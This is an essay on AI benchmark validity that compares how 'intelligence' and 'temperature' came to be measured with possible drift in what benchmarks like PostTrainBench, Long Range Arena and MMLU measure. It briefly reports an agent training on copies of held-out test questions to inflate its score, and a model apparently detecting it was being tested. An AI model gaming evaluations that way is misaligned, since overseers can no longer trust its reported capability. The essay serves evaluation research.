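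Boring's own examples show how much the two meanings differed. Some competent surgeons got low scores on the US Army's tests of recruits. Boring didn't doubt their skill, but he compared intelligence to the power of an engine, and said that the surgeons had less power and had taken longer to become good at their work. Most people would call a good surgeon intelligent, however long the training took.

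Psychologists also reported from the army results that the average "mental age" was about fourteen, which led to headlines about a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring objected that skill and knowledge keep growing throughout adult life, and that only the narrow quantity the tests measured stops growing. He blamed psychologists for the confusion because they had used "mental" for only part of the mind.

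The narrow quantity did have evidence behind it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, g. In the simplest version, a score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ,

where sᵢ is a special ability that only this test needs and λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g. If the scores and g are on a standard scale, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢ × λⱼ. Three tests with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A psychologist who sees only the correlations can work backwards, since 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is 0.8 squared.

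Some researchers think this sharpened the concept. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses a proposal by the psychologists Warne and Burningham to study g instead of "intelligence". Their reason is that cultures disagree about what intelligence is, while g is defined statistically. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores. Psychologists also study narrower groups of abilities, such as working memory, and disagree about how many groups there are. Some worry that g itself varies with the tests people choose.

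### Where values come in

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that, like "open-minded," both describes and praises. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence therefore means deciding which abilities deserve praise. The first IQ test, from 1905, was designed to identify schoolchildren with learning difficulties, so it had little reason to measure the ability to calm an angry crowd. Evidence that IQ is worth measuring also depends on values, since psychologists point out that it predicts health, education and careers, which people care about.

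They find the same choices in machine learning. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averages the scores on eight tasks and presents the result as progress towards general language understanding. Averaging is a judgement about what matters, because it gives each task the same importance. HELM, a later collection of tests, includes the detection of abusive text, and its creators acknowledge that their selection is contestable and incomplete.

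Some definitions are still better than others. Values can settle what is worth measuring without settling whether anyone has managed to measure it. Interest in steam engines, for example, helped direct the study of heat, but it couldn't make two gas thermometers give the same reading.

Using a measure can create evidence in its favour. If schools give better teaching to children with high IQ scores, those children will do better later, and the scores will seem to have predicted their success. Something similar can happen with benchmarks when high-scoring designs attract most of the money and work, and then improve faster than their rivals.

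### Four criteria

Temperature and IQ suggest four things to ask of a changed definition.

- *Do independent measures converge?* Agreement counts for little if one measure was adjusted to match another, or if decisions based on the score produced the result.
- *Does the new concept explain more than the old one?* Kelvin's temperature helps to explain how much work an engine can do, which sensations of heat never did.
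- *Do the earlier clear cases survive, and if not, has anyone argued for dropping them?* Fire is still hotter than ice. A metal bench in winter feels colder than a wooden one, but physicists say that their temperatures are the same, and explain the feeling by how fast metal draws heat from the skin.
- *Did people state the change openly?* Otherwise those who still use the old meaning can't object, because they don't know that anything has changed.

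IQ is a mixed case. Intelligence tests agree with one another considerably, and Boring was open about changing the definition and argued for his verdict on the surgeons. But g has no theory behind it comparable to the theory of heat engines, and the term "mental age" obscured the new definition from the public. Psychologists gained a more precise technical concept, but people who used it in place of the everyday concept of intelligence lost a distinction between quick learning and competence that Boring himself had kept.

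The criteria also separate two of the AI cases. ImageNet helped to define "classifying an image" as giving it one label from a list. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that ImageNet measures progress on classification only if its results agree with those of other reasonable tests. Its rankings of well-known designs largely do agree, as long as the pictures are photographs from the web. Researchers could therefore predict which designs would do well on new collections, which they could not do with the older, vague goal of building a visual system. The wider task survived as "detection", and the contest's rules were public. The narrower concept was an improvement for comparing designs on web photographs. Applying it to eye scans or satellite images was the kind of unchecked extension that Bridgman warned about.

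The Long Range Arena does badly on every criterion. Its ranking of models did not hold when the models were first pretrained on the task data, and it did not agree with tests on long documents. Models could solve some of the tasks from local clues, so a high "long-range" score explained less than its name suggested. Summarising long documents had clearly counted as a long-range task, but researchers who called Transformers weak at such tasks left it out without arguing that it didn't count, and nobody said that the definition had changed.

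### Abilities without a single quantity

A serious objection to the temperature model is that tests of an ability may have no single quantity to converge on. The journalist Walter Lippmann made this argument about intelligence before Boring's article appeared. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but that an intelligence test is a different sort of measure. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined a committee devising a one-hour test of athletic capacity for everyone. Such a test could give a weightlifter and a marathon runner each a score, but it is hard to say what quantity the score would measure.

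Correlations between tests don't prove that a general factor exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that they can arise without one. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random share of them. Two tests that use shares a and b will overlap by chance, and their scores will have a correlation of about √(ab). With shares of 64, 49 and 36 per cent, the correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same as in the example with g. The calculation that recovered a strength of 0.8 would still give 0.8, but it would be measuring how many skills the test uses.

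The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Joel Michell accused psychologists of assuming that mental attributes are quantities without checking. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that fitting statistical models to test answers does check this, because the models can fail to fit. Their reply is fair, but a good fit still doesn't show what the test measures.

Some other concepts may not be measurable on a single scale. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt say that concepts such as poverty need several measures, depending on the purpose. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper that draws on Chang's account, similarly argues that the meaning of quality of life cannot be standardised as temperature's can. In *Intervista a Hasok Chang*, an interview with Campaner and Cerri, Chang said that inventing a quantity leaves open whether it will prove coherent. Temperature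 did, but he thinks nobody knows yet whether happiness, which researchers now measure with questionnaires, will.

If careful measures of an ability keep disagreeing, Bridgman's rule of using a separate name for each procedure becomes good advice. Physicists had to make a similar distinction between the amount of heat and the temperature, because melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Xiaomi likewise tests long-context retrieval and reasoning separately, so nobody has to decide how good a model is at "long context" as a whole.

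## How redefinition can be detected, and why it is often missed

Some researchers stopped counting summarising as a long-range task without announcing it. People are likely to miss a change like that unless they look for it, and researchers designed most checks on benchmarks to find other faults, such as inflated scores or rankings that depend on training. Those checks do not show whether people now mean something different by a term such as "long-range".

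### Four obstacles

Often a benchmark can only be checked against other benchmarks. Anyone who doubts that contest scores predict accuracy on an algebra textbook can give a model the textbook questions and count the right answers. But mathematical reasoning is a construct, which, as Salaudeen and colleagues stress, nobody can measure directly. Someone who doubts that contest scores reflect reasoning can only compare them with other indirect signs of it, and for most models those signs are more benchmarks.

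An outside criterion may also change. The maintainers who judged patches for METR could become more lenient as AI writes more of their code. Standards can rise too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) test models on questions that people find easy, and call the reliability that people expect "a moving target". They think that dependable answers to hard mathematics problems will eventually count as basic. A model could then fail a test of basic competence without being any worse than one that passed in 2026.

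Results on different benchmarks may agree only because developers trained models towards all of them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared older and newer language models on MMLU, on the school-level questions of ARC (unrelated to ARC-AGI), and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When all three were in multiple-choice form, newer models scored about 7, 12 and 11 percentage points higher, respectively, than older models trained with the same amount of compute. The newer models therefore seemed more capable, since they led on three tests of different things.

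The researchers then tested the models without listing the options, by checking which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.8 points on MMLU, 0.1 on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, none of them statistically significant, so the newer models had mostly become better at choosing from a list.

Finally, designs that lost are often no longer available for comparison. ImageNot retrained nine famous networks, but not the ones researchers had dropped. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues considered retraining their language models on equal terms, but called it infeasible and too expensive. Kearns (2025) adds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so any study of released models may leave out those that did badly.

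The Pythia models scored no better than guessing on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which gave developers little reason to build larger versions. After equal training on these tasks, they performed about as well for the compute used to train them as Qwen 1.5, which had looked far superior. Researchers could discover this only because Pythia's weights are public.

### New and altered questions

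The most familiar check is to replace the test items, as Recht's group did with ImageNet's photographs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) applies this check to language models that seem to reproduce classic findings about human psychology. In a test of conformity, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed an effect of 46 per cent, which looked like a successful replication. When the researchers kept the experiment's structure but replaced its surface content, the effect fell to 4 per cent, probably because the model had recognised the famous experiment in its original form.

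Changing the questions does not always lower a result. In the same study, the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice influences the decision, grew when the content changed. The model's memory of the original experiment cannot easily explain this increase. The researchers suspect that the model detected that it was being tested.

New questions written in the same way as the old ones keep the old definition of the capability. A primary school that tests reading only by speed would still be testing only speed if it gave pupils a new page. Changing the question format as well as the content reveals more. Comparing two forms of MMLU showed that its usual score mixes knowledge with skill at multiple choice, but not whether people had started calling that mixture "knowledge".

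### Equal preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define "training on the test task" as using any knowledge about a test during training, short of training on its questions. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or choose the text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. To correct for it, they propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

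They studied 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pretraining, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

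The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer significant. In a reverse experiment, they gave practice to copies of the older models, which put the copies 8.6 and 22.3 points ahead of the originals. Giving all the models more practice removed these leads. Unequal preparation is therefore enough to create gaps of the size they had found.

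Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without training for each benchmark, τ averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of pairs. After each model had trained for each benchmark, τ averaged 0.76, or about 88 per cent of pairs. A single underlying quantity then accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores.

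Zhang and colleagues call that quantity a model's potential. Uneven practice cannot explain it, but it may be narrower than the name suggests. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, no model had more than 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had dropped six benchmarks on which practice gave odd results, such as many models not improving.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 per cent. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward whenever its response matches the answer it gives most often.

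Researchers gave equal practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that others had trained to reason. In published results, those versions had led the original by 27 points on average. After the practice, that lead almost disappeared. DeepSeek's version, trained on a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead, so its training had added more than familiarity.

Giving models equal training on a benchmark can also hide a real difference between them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. On the benchmark they were trained for, the advantage of larger models over smaller ones shrank to 0.014 in one family and 0.026 in another. On experiments outside the training set, it remained 0.104 and 0.172. Someone who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that size hardly mattered.

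Of the six cases, the Long Range Arena came closest to a test of this kind, when self-pretraining removed most of S4's lead. The method could show that the Arena's ranking depended on how the models were prepared, but not whether learning from scratch is part of "handling long sequences", which depends on what the network is for. A hospital that needs a model immediately wants one already prepared, while a company that plans to adapt a model cares more about how well it could perform afterwards.

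### Correlations between benchmarks

Psychologists test a construct by checking how test scores correlate. *Convergent validity* requires tests of the same ability to correlate with each other, and *discriminant validity* requires them to correlate less with tests of other abilities. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate no more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a geography quiz, there are no grounds for saying that models have a separate mathematical ability.

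A latent factor model extends Spearman's model of general intelligence to several abilities:

x = Lf + e.

For each AI model, x is the list of its benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, and e is error. The table L shows how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability. If the analysis finds a mathematical ability, both mathematics benchmarks should strongly depend on it and the geography quiz should not.

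Kearns applied the method to open models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems. The correlation between tasks averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks about looking up attributes in a list, and 0.11 between a task about sports and one about who is lying. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it (R² = 0.47). The apparent general ability could therefore partly reflect model size.

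To separate the two, Kearns added size to the analysis as a cause of ability and put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The analysis found three sizeable factors, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But when Kearns used the new scale without including size, the factors were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of scale had produced most of the result, so the number of abilities such an analysis finds can depend on a technical choice. Kearns's model also predicted scores on left-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

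Even a clear pattern of correlations does not show everything. Suppose the primary school doubts its reading test and adds a second, in which children read a news item aloud for a minute. For a sample of children, it also measures how well they retell a story, which is what the teachers originally wanted to know, and how fast they recite the alphabet. The correlations below are invented.

| | Story, words a minute | News, words a minute | Retelling | Alphabet speed |
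|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, words a minute | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| News, words a minute | 0.90 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Retelling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Alphabet speed | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |

Retelling accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in either reading score (0.20 squared). The two reading tests still have a correlation of 0.90 because both mostly measure how fast a child talks, as the alphabet column shows. If the school had only these two tests, it would take the high correlation as a sign that they worked. Numbers like these arise if each reading score is 0.93 times talking speed plus 0.20 times comprehension plus chance, with everything on a standard scale and comprehension unrelated to talking speed.

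Two tests that correlate at 0.90 can still differ widely in how they correlate with a third measure. If the story test correlates with retelling at 0.20, the news test's correlation with retelling could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. The school found the problem because it had an outside measure and somebody thought of the alphabet. In the comparison of older and newer language models, skill at multiple choice had the same role as talking speed.

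### How to get the highest score

Another check needs hardly any data. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 recommends that, before releasing a benchmark, its makers imagine training a model until it scores 90 per cent and ask what that model would still be unable to do. shash42 reasons that developers will eventually find the easiest way to raise the score, and that the benchmark measures whatever that way requires.

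The main example is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to test whether AI agents can do part of an AI researcher's job. It focuses on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. An agent receives a small pretrained model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. It must raise the model's score on the target test and may use any method except training on the test questions or substituting another model. Four small models and seven tests make 28 combinations.

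In the first results, the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the companies' own post-trained versions. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a short guide to the benchmark, says the final score reflects "broad post-training competence".

To maximise that score, shash42 argues, an agent should avoid anything ambitious. Ten hours on one processor is very little for reinforcement learning, and tests of health advice or creative writing also need a second model as a judge, which would have to share the processor. Distillation is easier. The agent downloads solutions written by a stronger model and trains the small model to imitate them. According to shash42, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two leading agents at the time, did this in most of their runs. A good score therefore depended heavily on finding a strong recent model to copy. A company with the world's best model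 has no stronger one to copy, so the scores are weak evidence that AI can improve the best AI.

Whether distillation is a shortcut is debatable. Rank and colleagues had themselves named it as a likely way to approach the companies' scores. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that it is widely used in the post-training of leading models, partly to pass abilities from a large model to a smaller one. An agent that distils well is doing real post-training work, but that work is not evidence of self-improvement at the frontier.

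The original results suggest that agents could gain points even more simply, by getting the models to answer in the right format. Many of the early failures were answers in the wrong format. The small models averaged 7.5 per cent when tested directly, but 18.1 per cent when the prompt included a few examples, without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

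Some agents broke the rules. MiniMax M2.5 trained a model on ten copies of the GPQA questions that would be used to test it. An AI judge looks for such violations, and any run it catches receives the untrained model's score.

Developers are now trying to raise *PostTrainBench* scores directly. The conference version of the paper reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four small models; the company's own version of that model scored 44.8. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that add structure to an agent's work and have raised its results on the benchmark.

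Benchmark makers can also try the shortcuts themselves. In earlier work, shash42 and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answer options alone to see how much they revealed about the correct answers. They also found that a system could answer at least half of MMMU-Pro, a test of understanding images, without seeing the images. Such experiments find only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to look for. They can show that a benchmark does not fully measure the capability it is named for, but not whether its users have forgotten this.

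### Questions that people find easy

Most makers of difficult benchmarks look for questions that challenge experts. Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. They kept a question only if at least three of four people got it right and at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wrote variants with different names, wording or layout. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

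Each model had six attempts at every question. If c of the six were correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This gives 1 for six correct attempts, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for a family. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86 per cent.

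For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the lower figure is mainly due to a few questions that it missed almost every time. Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers in a family right about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it actually did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

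Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The opposite was true of people, who did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics or language. A definition of ability based only on what experts find hard would leave out counting mugs, which nobody would normally think to test.

There is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent. People were tested only on the original questions, and individuals got 90.8 per cent of them right on one attempt, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would get all four questions in a family right only 68 per cent of the time.

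Selecting questions that models fail also distorts later comparisons. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of getting any question right, and a designer keeps only the questions it missed. That model scores 0 per cent on the new benchmark, but an equally good model scores 70 per cent, as shash42 points out. Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter, and they acknowledge that their questions are not a fair sample of everyday requests.

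Another of their filters is indirectly relevant to redefinition. Reviewers kept only questions that it would seem absurd for a leading model to get wrong. That judgement relies on an older, wider idea of what a capable system should be able to do. If models kept making such mistakes but people stopped finding them surprising, that would hint that the idea had narrowed.

### Dated definitions

The working test for redefinition compares the results of applying an early definition and a current one. It is the only test that examines the concept itself. A researcher can collect the definitions from papers, documentation and release notes, but needs more than the one year of announcements that Baack and colleagues studied.

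In PostTrainBench, one agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own post-trained version. Rank and colleagues cautioned in March 2026 that such a model is more specialised, and that the result does not imply that agents can produce a versatile assistant. An agent that did equally well on all 28 combinations of model and test would have produced 28 narrow models. Under Epoch AI's description, that agent would have broad post-training competence, but by Rank and colleagues' account it would not yet have shown that it could make one good general assistant.

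This is weak evidence of a change, because Epoch AI's guide is undated and "broad" may only mean that the score covers many tasks. The example also shows how easily a researcher could manufacture a redefinition. Researchers usually state their ambitions in a paper's abstract and their doubts in its limitations section, so comparing the limitations section of an early paper with the abstract of a later one will make almost any concept appear to have drifted. It is safer to compare abstracts with abstracts and announcements with announcements.

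Words change meaning for many reasons, so the researcher should also follow a similar term that no popular benchmark covers. Readers who expect a drift may see one that isn't there, so those who apply the definitions should not know when each was written. Even with these precautions, the method covers only people who publish, and engineers may use a word quite differently when they talk to each other.

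### A procedure and its cost

A careful evaluator could combine these tests, starting with the cheap ones.

1. Write down the claim that the score is supposed to support, and find definitions of the ability from before the benchmark.
2. Ask how a developer would reach 90 per cent, and what the resulting model would still lack. Have a small model or an AI agent try the likely shortcuts.
3. Test with new questions in the old form, then with the same content in a different form.
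4. Give all the models equal practice, using at least two sets of practice material, and test them on something outside that material too. Include a design that did badly on the benchmark, if one still runs.
5. Compare the scores with a measure that ought to agree, with one that ought not to, and with the judgement of people who use the results. Keep some of the work they judged, so that later judges can rate it again and reveal whether their standards have moved.
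6. Have two readers, working separately and without dates, apply the early and recent definitions to the same systems.

Steps 2 to 5 can show that the score has diverged from the capability it was meant to measure, and step 6 can show whether the name of that capability has come to mean what the score measures.

The first two steps might take a few days. New questions take more work than they seem to, because many turn out to be unusable. Kelly and colleagues wrote 315 complete families and kept 136. They also collected 1,260 human answers, or roughly 32 hours of answering at the median time of a minute and a half each, not counting the time needed to check the answers.

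Equal practice is expensive on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 trained models and tried three training settings for each, which took 4,392 training runs. An evaluator with ten models, three benchmarks and the same three settings would need 90 runs. Equal practice costs more for agents. One pass through PostTrainBench with Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to about $840 for processors and $750 for the model, and several passes are advisable because results vary by chance.

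Expert judgement is harder to get in quantity. METR's comparison required working maintainers to read 296 patches. The definitions also take time. If two people each spend 20 minutes per document on 100 documents, they will need about 67 hours in total.

Redefinition is easy to miss partly because the method that can detect it, comparing definitions, takes perhaps two weeks of reading and produces no ranking or better score for developers to announce. Writing new questions fits the routine of building benchmarks and produces a number that developers can put in a table, but it cannot detect a change of meaning.
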